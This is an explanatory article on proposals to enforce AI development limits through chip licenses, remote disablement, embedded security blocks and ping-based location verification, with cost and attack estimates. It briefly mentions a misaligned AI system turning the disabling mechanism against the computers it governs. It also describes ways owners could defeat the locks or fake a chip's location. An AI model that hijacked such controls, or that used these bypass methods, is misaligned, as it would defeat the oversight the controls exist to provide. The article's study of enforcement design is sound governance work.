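# Remote disablement and licensing of AI chips as enforcement short of force

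## What does it mean to disable an AI chip remotely, and who proposed it?

Remote disablement of AI chips is a proposed way to enforce limits on AI development. An outside body, such as a regulator or a group of governments, would be able to stop the processors in a data center without sending anyone into the building. In the best-known designs, each chip has a lock that periodically needs a new electronic permit, and the outside body disables the chip by withholding the next one. The researchers who developed these designs, mainly in 2023 and 2024, wanted first to make smuggled chips useless. They also wanted to solve the harder problem of halting a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, when a law or an international agreement forbids it.

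### The chips, and why they sit together

An AI chip is a processor specialized for the arithmetic behind AI models, mostly huge numbers of multiplications and additions. Nvidia's H100 is the best-known example, and Google's TPUs do similar work. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) distinguishes these data-center chips from the graphics processors in gaming computers because they can exchange data with one another much faster.

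Those links matter because no single chip could finish a large run. Engineers count computation in FLOP, single operations such as one multiplication. Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size above which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report to the government. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at the precision common in training, and developers get perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. One chip would need

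10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds,

or about 8,000 years. A hundred thousand chips would need a month. They can't simply work apart for that month, though. Training consists of thousands or millions of small corrections to the model, and the chips normally have to pool their partial results for each correction before starting on the next, so slow links leave expensive hardware idle. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, give more than 100,000 H100s as a typical figure for a leading developer, usually in one data center or campus. They add that developers are keen to spread runs over several sites.

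Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so the proposals concentrate on training. Once a model is trained, anyone who has the file can copy it and run it on a cluster too small to notice.

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. His colleagues have drafted an agreement for this, and its limits give some idea of what could count as an "unauthorized" training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would prohibit all training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for anything between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have exceeded the limit.

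Very few companies can make the hardware for such a run. Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates most of them. The Dutch firm ASML supplies the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and a handful of suppliers make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. Barnett notes that new semiconductor processes have taken decades to mature, so a newcomer can't quickly build a rival supply chain. This concentration is the main attraction for anyone who wants a lock on every new AI chip, because only a few firms, mostly in countries allied with the United States, would have to install it. The lock would affect few other chip users, since high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023, according to figures that O'Gara and colleagues cite.

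### Signatures, firmware and the check at start-up

A lock of this kind needs a way to tell a genuine permit from a forgery. Digital signatures do this with a pair of matching numbers called keys. The signer uses a private key, which it keeps secret, to compute a short code from a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the code fits the message, and changing one character of the message makes the check fail. As far as anyone knows, today's computers can't work out the private key from the public one. A chip can therefore store the public key of the authorizer (the body that signs the permits) without hiding it, because an attacker who reads it still can't forge a permit.

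The lock may be part of the firmware, the low-level software that a chip loads at start-up to control its basic functions. An owner who could replace the firmware could delete the lock. The standard defense is secure boot, in which the hardware checks at start-up that the firmware has the manufacturer's valid signature, and the chip won't run without it. But firmware from before the lock existed also has a valid signature. Rollback protection stops an owner from reinstalling it by using a counter that only goes up and rejecting any version below the current count.

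In attestation, the chip itself signs a report of its identity and firmware state with its own private key, so that someone far away can confirm which firmware version is running. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) concluded from Nvidia's public documentation that the H100 already had the most important features a basic lock would need, including secure boot and rollback protection.

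The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that Apple already uses such mechanisms to keep unauthorized apps off iPhones and that Google uses them to check the chips in its data centers. But the commercial versions generally don't have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip in a laboratory, and CNAS says they would need hardening before anyone relied on them against smugglers or states.

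### The dead-man's switch

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a design that does not rely on sending the chip an "off" command, because nobody can count on the signal reaching a chip that is in an unknown place, behind shielding, and without an internet connection. Someone running a forbidden cluster would deliberately create those conditions.

A dead-man's switch avoids this problem because the device shuts down unless approval keeps arriving. A prepaid electricity meter works in much the same way, stopping the supply when the credit runs out without the utility having to send anyone. Hiding the chip no longer helps its owner, because a chip that the authorizer can't reach doesn't get its next permit. A legitimate owner with a disconnected data center can still get permits, since each one is only a small signed file. In Petrie's 2024 design, the owner could email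 the chips' identity numbers to the regulator and load the files that came back.

A chip with a valid permit keeps working until the permit expires, even if the authorizer decides sooner to disable it. A later CNAS paper, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), states that licensing "does not imply an at-will remote shutdown capability" and does not advocate one. Shorter permits would reduce the delay, but any broken connection could then shut out lawful users. Petrie suggests permits that last for days, long enough to restore contact by another route. "Remote disablement" is therefore a slightly misleading name for something closer to refusing to renew a permit.

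Two other measures have similar names but work differently. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart, also at MIRI, discuss emergency shutdowns in which the operator agrees to unplug a data center or particular servers, and outsiders confirm it from the power draw or by camera. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan US bill from July 2026, would make leading AI companies build a switch to shut down their models and let the Department of Homeland Security order the companies to use it, as Stan (2026) reported in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*.

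There are three kinds of proposals that act on the chip itself. Licenses, the permits just described, each let one particular chip do a set amount of work, after which the chip halts. Location checks time a chip's signed replies to messages from servers in known places, which puts an upper bound on the chip's distance from them. A location check disables a chip only if a wrong or missing reply causes the chip to lose its license or triggers a lock. Usage limits leave the chip running but cap something that large-scale training needs, such as fast links to many other chips.

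### Where disablement falls between sanctions and air strikes

Governments have other tools for stopping a rival's AI project, and the case for remote disablement depends on what those tools can't do. The mildest are diplomacy, economic sanctions and export controls. Export controls are still expanding. In November 2026, CBS News reported on a temporary US rule to limit foreign countries' use of advanced chips through data centers elsewhere (*After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*).

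In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe an escalation ladder that starts with espionage and moves on to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a rival's training data or making its chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that feed them, then physical strikes on the same targets, and finally wider hostilities. They expect states to climb this ladder rather than let a rival gain a decisive lead, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They also mention "joint off-switches" as the multilateral counterpart of sabotage.

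Remote disablement falls between sanctions and sabotage. An export ban can stop future shipments but doesn't affect chips already installed. Refusing a license does affect those chips, provided that they have the lock. Sabotage can too, but it requires breaking into a network or a building. "Short of force" here means that the authorizer withholds a license, which it can reverse by signing a new one, without breaking into or destroying anything. A government whose data centers shut down because of a foreign decision could still regard that as an attack.

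Even people who want a worldwide halt do not yet rely much on remote disablement. Scher and colleagues would begin enforcement with diplomacy and sanctions, and leave room for countries to escalate to "other means at their disposal". To check how chips are used, they would start with inspectors who have continuing physical access, and develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips over time. One reason is that an owner whose chips nobody has located can decline the firmware update.

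### Where the proposals came from

The idea of a switch that triggers when a signal stops is older than the current chip proposals. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (2021) describes an emergency reset for all computing devices, meant to eradicate a hostile superintelligence. A radio broadcast or an internet message could trigger the reset, as could a component inside the device if it stopped receiving a regular "All-OK" signal.

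Shavit's March 2023 paper was narrower and much more practical, dealing only with specialized chips and large training runs. His plan was modeled on nuclear inspection, in which inspectors have to establish whether centrifuges are producing reactor fuel or material for bombs. Firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in a chip's memory. Developers would keep records of their training, inspectors would match snapshots from a random sample of chips to those records, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock. The plan would reveal a forbidden run, possibly months later, and leave the response to governments. It includes no way to turn a chip off. Shavit also acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use, many without the necessary security features and some perhaps impossible to find.

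The push toward locks came largely from export policy. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips. In the same rule, published in the Federal Register as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it asked the public for technical ways to keep exported chips from being combined in large numbers to train powerful models. Products with such a limit could be exempt from the controls. The department's example was a unit of up to 256 AI chips with fast links inside and an outside connection no faster than one gigabyte a second. This would limit how the chips could be used, but the department did not ask for a way to switch them off.

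Two think tanks proposed one anyway. On January 8, 2024, CNAS published a report calling for a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware and, where required, its operating license were up to date. CNAS estimated that leading firms could have adequate hardware security ready in 18 months to four years. Ten days later the RAND Corporation published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, whose subtitle repeats the wording of the Commerce request, including the export classification numbers. The paper covers both offline licensing and a "fixed set" of chips with restricted outside links, much like the department's example. Petrie, who credits the two reports with the licensing idea, followed in April with a simpler version that he thought manufacturers could deliver within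 a year as a firmware update.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues wrote in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that remote enforcement might be justified only if the expected harm from AI were extremely high, because hackers or even a misaligned AI system could use the disabling mechanism against the computers it was supposed to govern.

The designs' origins in export control still show in the attackers they are meant to withstand. Petrie's 2025 paper treats a secret, billion-dollar project outside any government as the main adversary, and it labels a state that openly attacks chips in its possession the "ambitious" case. Stopping a government's own training run would require success in the ambitious case. Congress is still focused on smuggling. In mid-November 2026, the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track advanced chips, was one of three chip-security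 bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defense authorization, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

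## How does a license make a chip stop computing?

A license-based lock has to tell genuine licenses from forgeries, count the chip's work, and stop or slow the chip when its allowance runs out. O'Gara and colleagues, using terms from RAND's 2024 paper, call these parts the license, the meter and the throttling action. The clearest example of them working together is the firmware design Petrie published in 2024. He wanted it to be quick to deliver and barely noticeable to approved owners, so it only turns chips on and off.

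### What is in a license

Petrie's license is a small file with three entries: the identity number of one chip, a serial number for the license, and the number of clock cycles permitted. The authorizer signs the file, and the chip checks the signature with a public key stored in its firmware. An owner can't replace this key, because that would change the firmware and invalidate the manufacturer's signature on it.

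Before signing a license, the authorizer can ask the owner where the chips are and what they are for. The chipmaker's existing servers could then deliver the signed license files. Each license names one chip, so the authorizer can refuse to license specific chips, such as those inspectors find missing from a data center, and leave the rest running.

A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step. The example license in Petrie's paper allows 10¹⁵ cycles. An H100 running at about 1.7 gigahertz goes through 1.7 billion cycles a second, so the license lasts

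10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 590,000 seconds,

or about 6.8 days. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second that developers get in practice, the chip would do roughly 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP in that time. In a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips, each chip would get through four such licenses and start on a fifth. The authorizer would have to sign about half a million files in a month, which is trivial for a computer.

Petrie chose to count cycles because they track running time, which makes for simple rules, and because every AI chip can count them. A chip also tends to have several clocks, which the firmware could compare to catch tampering. But a cycle count doesn't measure how much computation the chip does. If a newer chip does twice as much arithmetic in each cycle, or a developer switches to less precise numbers that the chip handles twice as fast, the same license allows twice the computation. The authorizer would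 have to license fewer cycles to compensate.

Other proposals meter the work more directly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the chip count FLOP. RAND's list of quantities to meter, which O'Gara and colleagues reproduce, also includes energy, memory traffic and traffic between chips. A training run spread over thousands of chips produces a great deal of traffic between them, while a chip working alone produces almost none. An allowance based on that traffic would therefore run down fastest during the kind of work the proposals are meant to limit, though it would also run down when several chips together serve a finished model to users. Metering more than one quantity makes the count harder to fake.

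Much of the counting hardware already exists. The H100 has counters for FLOP, memory accesses, link traffic and power, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 mechanisms by Ansari (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Chester. But engineers added those counters for debugging, and they can be accessed through firmware interfaces. Ansari considers a lock built on them the cheapest option and the weakest against anyone determined to bypass it.

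### From start-up to halt

When the chip starts, secure boot checks the firmware's signature in the usual way. The licensing code then takes over.

1. The chip looks in its own memory for a license. It may hold several, so that work doesn't stop every time one runs out.
2. It checks the signature, compares the chip number in the license with its own, and makes sure that the serial number is higher than that of any license it has used before. It also rejects an absurd allowance, such as a negative one.
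3. If no license passes, the chip reports an error, asks for a new license and does no computation until one arrives.
4. If a license passes, the chip records the serial number in secure memory and then adds the allowance to its meter. From here on it works normally.
5. The meter counts down with the clock cycles. At zero the chip halts and goes back to the first step.

The chip records the serial number before it fills the meter because otherwise an owner who found a way to block the recording could run the chip for a week and then present the same license again.

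All of this is software, so the design needs secure boot and rollback protection to keep an owner from loading firmware without the lock. New chips could leave the factory with the rollback counter already advanced. Customers who already own chips have to install the update and advance the counter themselves. Petrie would ask for an attestation afterwards, since an owner might install the new firmware without advancing the counter and so keep the option of going back.

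A bug in a single release could undo much of this protection. If the manufacturer signs a version that turns out to let owners bypass the lock, it can fix the bug and tell everyone to update, but a chip whose counter still permits the faulty version can keep running it indefinitely. Petrie therefore wants outside researchers to attack each version before release, and suggests a bounty for anyone who reports a flaw privately.

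The design is vaguest about the meter and how the chip would halt. Chipmakers don't publish the details that determine how firmware would stop an H100, or whether an owner could disable that step or arrange work so that the chip never checks its meter. Petrie advises tying the check to an operation that the chip performs constantly and can't easily do without. If two meters give different readings, the chip should discard the rest of its allowance.

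He still thought the job fairly small, estimating roughly three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version. He compared it to the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021. A license lock is probably simpler because it doesn't have to distinguish one kind of work from another, as that limit did. He expected a version with better hardware security to take two to four years, and it could use the same license format as the firmware version it replaced.

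### Copies, replays and stockpiles

A license is a file that anyone can copy. The chip number prevents the most damaging use of a copy, running thousands of chips on one license. This works only if every chip has a unique number that the owner can read but can't change. A chip without one could generate a random number and store it permanently.

Stopping an owner from reusing a license on the same chip is harder, because the chip has to keep a record of which licenses it has used. Ordinary flash memory isn't secure enough for this, because the owner could copy its contents, use a license, and then write the old contents back, erasing the record of that use. Signing the record doesn't help, because the old record also has a valid signature.

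The chip needs memory that can change in only one direction. Rollback protection already depends on such memory, often eFuses, which are microscopic links that a chip can burn out but never restore. Petrie proposes recording licenses in spare eFuses. A chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare, and Nvidia's public documentation doesn't give the number for the H100.

That shortage limits how short licenses can be. If each license burns one fuse, five years of continuous running on 6.8-day licenses would take about 270 fuses. A chip with 50 spare fuses would need licenses that last more than five weeks. When the chip loses power, it also loses the rest of its current license, because saving the meter reading would again require memory that the owner can't rewrite. Each restart therefore uses up a license and a fuse. An authorizer could make licenses longer, but then it would have to wait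 longer for a refusal to take effect.

Petrie's alternative for chips without secure memory is to require new permission each time the chip starts. The chip generates a request containing a random number, the owner passes it to the authorizer, and the authorizer signs that request. An old reply won't work because it contains the wrong number, so the chip doesn't have to keep a record of earlier replies. The owner does have to contact the authorizer after every restart, and Petrie considered the system more complex for that reason. He returned to the idea the following year.

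An owner can still ask for licenses early and save them. Ten licenses of the example size would keep a chip running for 68 days after the authorizer stopped signing. Petrie suggests that the authorizer issue more licenses only after receiving an attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. But a chip without a spare license stops whenever a delivery is late, so the authorizer has to allow some stockpile to avoid interrupting lawful users, and it has to decide how large that stockpile may be.

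### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

In RAND's version of offline licensing, Ansari reports, an unlicensed chip falls back to 1 percent of its computing performance instead of halting. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on the governance of openly released models, allows for either throttling or a shut-off when a license expires. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, suggest letting a chip always perform a basic set of safe actions. They would also allow licenses for particular activities, so that a chip could lose permission for one kind of work and keep it for others.

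Throttling is appealing when a hospital's or bank's license is late because of a clerical mistake, since its machines would still respond. A single chip running at 1 percent of its normal speed is close to off, since work that took a month would take about eight years.

A throttle that makes a few hundred smuggled chips worthless could still leave a leading developer with enough capacity for a forbidden training run. If the throttle slows everything evenly, 100,000 chips at 1 percent speed can do as much arithmetic as 1,000 chips at full speed. That comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, the limit above which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training altogether. The remedy would be to slow the chips further, or to throttle the traffic between them in particular, so that they could work individually but not together.

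RAND, O'Gara and colleagues, and Al Ramiah and colleagues all cite Intel On Demand as a commercial precedent. Customers paid for a license that unlocked features already built into Intel's Xeon server processors, the general-purpose chips that run most of a data center's ordinary software. The features included Software Guard Extensions, which shield a program from the rest of the computer, and circuits that speed up data transfer, analytics and encryption. HPCwire (2023) reported that, in the generation Intel launched in January 2023, On Demand was available on 36 of 52 processors, with list prices from $624 to $10,710.

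Intel sold the licenses in two ways, according to TweakTown. Under the "activation" model, the customer paid once for a feature. Under the "consumption" model, Intel metered use, which is closer to what the AI proposals need.

Intel put license checks into most of a server product line, so the technique is clearly practical for a chipmaker that wants it. But Intel On Demand is a limited precedent because it controlled only extra features. A Xeon without a license still worked as a processor, and a customer who disliked the price could do without the extras. Nobody had much reason to spend millions of dollars on breaking the license checks, whereas the backers of a forbidden training run might.

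Intel has also given up On Demand. TechSpot reported that the company archived the project's public code on November 10, 2025, and no longer plans to support it. The feature is missing from the current Xeon 6 processors, and HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* gives its unpopularity as the likely reason. Ansari's survey, from April 2026, still repeats RAND's description of On Demand as commercially viable. Its end suggests that chipmakers won't keep such a lock for long if buyers resent it, unless a government requires or rewards it.

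### Thousands of locks on one chip

A firmware lock checks the license in one place, so an attacker who bypasses that check can use the whole chip. Petrie's 2025 design spreads the check over thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, placed among the chip's ordinary circuits. Each block contains a random-number generator, a signature checker and a counter for its allowance, and controls a piece of logic the chip needs to work.

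Each block's counter is at zero when the chip powers on, so the block starts out locked. The block generates a nonce, a 128-bit random number, which the chip sends to the authorizer through the owner. If the authorizer approves, it signs a license for that nonce and sends it back. The block checks the signature against a public key hardwired into the circuit at the factory, then adds the licensed amount to its counter. The counter drops by one each time the block performs its operation, and the block stops performing it when the counter reaches zero.

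That operation can be very simple. A block might do part of the chip's addition, or it might be a switch that sends a packet of data left if the first digit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. A processor in which some additions fail or some packets are not delivered produces useless output. The designers would have to audit the finished layout to confirm that every route through the chip passes through several blocks. Otherwise an owner could rewrite the software to use only the routes without one.

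This solves the memory problem of the firmware design. The blocks keep no record of old licenses, because an old license contains an old nonce. Petrie works out the chance that a new nonce happens to match one that the authorizer has already signed. He assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, two licenses a day for every block, and five years of use:

10³ × 10⁶ × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10¹² licenses.

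The paper prints a figure ten times as large, 36 × 10¹², which would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip. The error doesn't change the conclusion. With 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible nonces, the chance of a match is about 10⁻²⁶ using the corrected figure and 10⁻²⁵ using the printed one.

The blocks are also cheap in silicon. The random-number generator can be a ring oscillator, a loop of gates whose timing wavers unpredictably, and one published design needs only about 70 transistors. The signature checker is by far the largest part, at roughly 9,000 logic gates. With four transistors to a gate, plus a little for everything else, a block comes to about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would take

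10,000 × 40,000 = 4 × 10⁸ transistors,

which is 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

### Why many locks favor the defender

In most computer security, the attacker has the advantage because the defender has to close every hole and the attacker needs only one. Petrie argues that locking a chip can reverse this. To use the chip, an attacker has to get past the blocks one after another without breaking the logic they control, and a single mistake can ruin the result.

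Some invented numbers show how strong the effect could be. Suppose someone has a method that disables a block 99.9 percent of the time and destroys the neighboring circuit otherwise. Against a single lock, that is nearly as good as having the key. Against 10,000 blocks, the chance of getting through them all is 0.999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, or about 1 in 22,000. The attacker would then have to start again on the next chip, and a large training run needs tens of thousands of chips. (Petrie says in one passage that an attacker would need to defeat every block and in another that most of them would do. The answer presumably depends on how many faults a computation can survive.)

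The calculation assumes that each block is a separate obstacle. It doesn't cover attacks that defeat all of them at once by using a stolen signing key, a backdoor added at the factory, or a circuit error that all 10,000 blocks share. The blocks' resistance to lasers and other physical attacks is a separate question.

To guard against shared flaws, Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block on the same chip. Some could use other signature methods, including ones that should resist quantum computers. Others could do without the random-number generator, whose quality is hard to verify. They would form each nonce from a fixed block number and a counter made of antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage permanently closes. Issuing one license a day for five years would need fewer than 2,000 antifuses. The weakness is that the high voltage comes from outside the block, so an owner who cut it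 off might keep the counter from advancing.

The most unusual variant uses no cryptography. The factory writes 10,000 secret random bits into the block and gives the authorizer a copy. The block's nonce specifies 50 positions, and the license is the list of bits at those positions. Each license reveals up to 50 new bits, so an owner who kept all of the roughly 100 licenses issued over five years would know at most 5,000 bits, or half. Forging the next license would then mean guessing about 25 unknown bits, which have 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible values. If the block imposes a one-second delay on each attempt, trying them all takes about a year. This is weak by cryptographic standards, but a breakthrough in code-breaking wouldn't shorten the attack, and the attacker would have to repeat it for every such block on every chip.

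### What the extra locks cost

The firmware design needs about one license per chip each week. On Petrie's assumptions of 1,000 blocks per chip and two licenses per block each day, a cluster of 100,000 chips would need 200 million licenses a day, or about 2,300 a second. If the data center lost power, every block would be locked when it came back, and it would need 100 million licenses before all its chips worked again. Servers can sign 2,300 licenses a second, but the exchange has to be automatic and very reliable.

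Licensing also requires data to leave the data center regularly. Petrie estimates around 10 kilobytes of nonces per chip, and he expects operators of disconnected data centers to worry about this. The worry is reasonable, because stolen information is easy to hide in a stream of random-looking numbers.

Reliability is the other concern. Using many blocks makes a chip harder to attack, but it also raises the chance that an honest owner's chip will have a faulty one. If one block in a million failed on its own, 1 percent of chips with 10,000 blocks would contain a dead one. Petrie says that chips already include many components that have to work, and that manufacturers know how to test them. He is more worried about the physical design, since thousands of additional circuits have to fit into a layout in which signals must arrive on time. He would put the blocks where the timing has some slack.

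Ansari compares this with a design described by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, in which a single supervising processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure handles all data going into and out of the AI chip. One enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but it brings back the single point of failure, and nobody has published figures on how much it would slow the chip down. Ansari leans toward the enclosure for international verification. The existing counters might be enough to start with for domestic rules, where owners mostly cooperate. The choice seems open, because redundant blocks are attractive mainly against attacks that must be repeated on each block, and only tests on physical chips could show how many attacks are of that kind.

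### Prototypes

The embedded off-switch exists only as a design so far, and Petrie reports no test chip. Ansari classifies hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

In a Princeton senior thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) wrote and verified circuit code for a kill switch in two GPU designs. The switch acts on an "off" signal rather than an expiring license.

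The most similar design that runs on real hardware appeared in November. In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built a gate that lets an accelerator start a job only with an unused approval. The gate sits on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture, and is the only path from the ordinary processor to a circuit that multiplies matrices for a small language model. A job consists of 12 settings, such as where to find the inputs and how large the matrices are. A separate board encrypts the complete list together with a sequence number. Before passing the settings on, the gate checks the entire message, requires a higher sequence number than any it has accepted before, and marks the approval as used.

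In tests, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or repeated. It delayed the start of each job by about ten microseconds. The sequence number serves the same purpose as the serial number in Petrie's 2024 license, and the gate likewise records an approval before acting on it. But each approval covers much less computation. A single pass through the language model takes 210 jobs, each with its own approval, whereas Petrie's example license covers nearly a week of any computation the owner chooses. An older design called Graviton makes a similar check inside a GPU, but its developers emulated the modified GPU in software.

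El-Hadedy built the gate to protect a device from its own faulty or hijacked software, and so assumes that someone trustworthy controls the hardware. A reset wipes the gate's secret key and its memory of past jobs. Whoever can reset the gate, which on a forbidden cluster would be the owner, could load a different key.

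## How can a chip's location be verified?

An authorizer can ask an owner where a chip is before signing its license, but the owner can lie. The leading way to check is ping-based location verification, which times the chip's signed replies to servers (called landmarks) in known places.

Most of the interest in verifying a chip's location comes from export enforcement. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

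### What a reply time proves

Nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300,000 km a second. If the reply arrives a time t after the landmark sent its message, the signal has gone to the chip and back in that time, so the chip's distance d can be no more than

d = ct ÷ 2,

where c is the speed of light. That allows 150 km for each millisecond of waiting. Light in optical fiber is about a third slower, which brings the figure down to 100 km.

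Beijing is some 4,500 km from Singapore, so a signal needs at least 30 milliseconds for the 9,000 km round trip, or 45 through fiber. Suppose an owner claims that a chip is in Singapore, and a landmark there gets a reply in 2 milliseconds. The chip must be within 300 km of the landmark and can't be in Beijing, whatever equipment the owner has. If the reply takes 80 milliseconds, the limit rises to 12,000 km, and the chip might be in Beijing or in Singapore on a congested line.

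An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than light allows, so the test can prove that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far from one. A landmark in Beijing would be little use for finding smuggled chips, because their owners would delay the replies. Regulators instead have to put landmarks in permitted places and require owners to show that their chips are close to one. Using several landmarks can narrow the area, because each reply time limits the chip to a circle around that landmark, and the chip must lie inside all the circles. Added delay widens the circles, so it never excludes the chip's true position.

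In IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), Brass and Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tried the method on real network timings. They imagined a landmark in Osaka and a chip that a Japanese company had bought. Their formula uses the one-way time, which is half the round trip, and the speed of light in fiber. From a data center in Tokyo the one-way time was 4.665 milliseconds, so the chip could be at most

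4.665 × 200 = 933 km

from Osaka. That circle stops short of China. From Shanghai the time was 24.24 milliseconds, which gives 4,848 km and leaves much of China inside the circle. The Shanghai chip would fail the test, although the result wouldn't reveal that it was in Shanghai.

The fiber speed is an assumption about the owner's equipment, and a radio or laser link could be faster. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, and using that speed raises the limit for the Tokyo chip to about 1,400 km. Shanghai is roughly 1,360 km from Osaka, so the Osaka landmark could no longer show that a lawful chip in Tokyo was not in Shanghai. Brass and Aarne thought that the stricter assumption might leave more than half of lawful chips unable to pass. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem there, and the general solution is to place landmarks close to the chips.

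Long delays are a poor guide to distance because internet traffic takes indirect routes. Brass and Aarne found an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai and about 349 between Seoul and Bratislava, though Bratislava is roughly nine times as far away. Some algorithms try to correct for this by learning the usual delays and using them to estimate a device's location. With well-placed landmarks, the best have a median error below 10 km. But these estimates are easier to manipulate than a hard limit on distance. Brass and Aarne cite a 2010 experiment by Gill and colleagues in which selective delays moved a device's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection.

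A hard limit avoids that trick, because a chip that answers too slowly just fails. Owners can still try to remove the ordinary internet's detours and queues by leasing dark fiber, meaning unused cable that carries only their own traffic. This matters most near borders. Kaliningrad, in Russia, is about 100 km from Gdansk, in Poland, and Brass and Aarne put the cost of a leased strand between them at $7,800 to $117,000 a month. To exclude Kaliningrad whatever link the owner uses, a landmark in Gdansk would have to insist on a reply within

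2 × 100 ÷ 300,000 = 0.00067 seconds,

or two-thirds of a millisecond. That time would also have to cover the chip's work in signing the reply, since every extra millisecond allows another 150 km.

Verifying a chip's location with landmarks works only if the landmarks are trustworthy, because whoever controls one can falsify the times it reports. Brass and Aarne cite work by Jiang and colleagues in which an attacker who manipulated a third of the landmarks shifted a device's apparent position by about 700 km. Landmarks inside a country that might want to cheat would give more precise location readings there, but that country's agents could also reach them more easily.

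### Why GPS is weaker

GPS can be accurate to about three meters, while ping methods are usually accurate to between 10 and 1,000 km, but GPS signals can be faked. A GPS receiver calculates its own position from satellite broadcasts and then reports it. The civilian broadcasts are unencrypted, so a transmitter near the chip can imitate them, and the chip would then sign a false position without detecting the error. Brass and Aarne cite a working attack that cost about $200, and a 2013 demonstration in which University of Texas researchers steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments registering anything wrong.

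Satellite signals are also unreliable inside a data center full of metal and electrical noise. Receivers that resist spoofing exist, but they typically need extra parts such as several antennas, and an AI chip has little spare room. Encrypted GPS signals are reserved for military use.

Other methods infer a device's location from its internet address, nearby wifi networks or cell towers. The owner also controls much of this evidence, and can route traffic through a computer in another country. Brass and Aarne mention an attack on such a system that cost less than $120. GPS might be enough for owners who would face serious trouble for lying, but smugglers have already accepted that risk.

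### What it would cost, and the CSET study

Ping checks need little equipment. The landmarks can be ordinary servers with good connections, and only the landmark's clock has to be accurate. Brass and Aarne conclude that the chips need no new hardware because a firmware update could use circuits they already have, as does AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Dorsey (2026) writes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated the technique on H100s, and The Decoder reported that Nvidia has software that infers location from network delay.

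Brass and Aarne estimated that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. They expected it to need a few dozen landmarks at most, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to host and maintain. Setting up 36 landmarks and running them for three years would cost between $270,000 and $810,000. They called these figures extremely tentative. Even at ten times these figures, the system would cost very little compared with the chips it tracked.

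In *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), the most thorough assessment so far, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) are more cautious about the cost. They call location verification "feasible but non-trivial". Besides servers, their system needs someone to keep track of where each chip is supposed to be and inspectors to follow up alerts in person.

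CSET compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and three kinds of geolocation (GPS, network clues and pings). It judged each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

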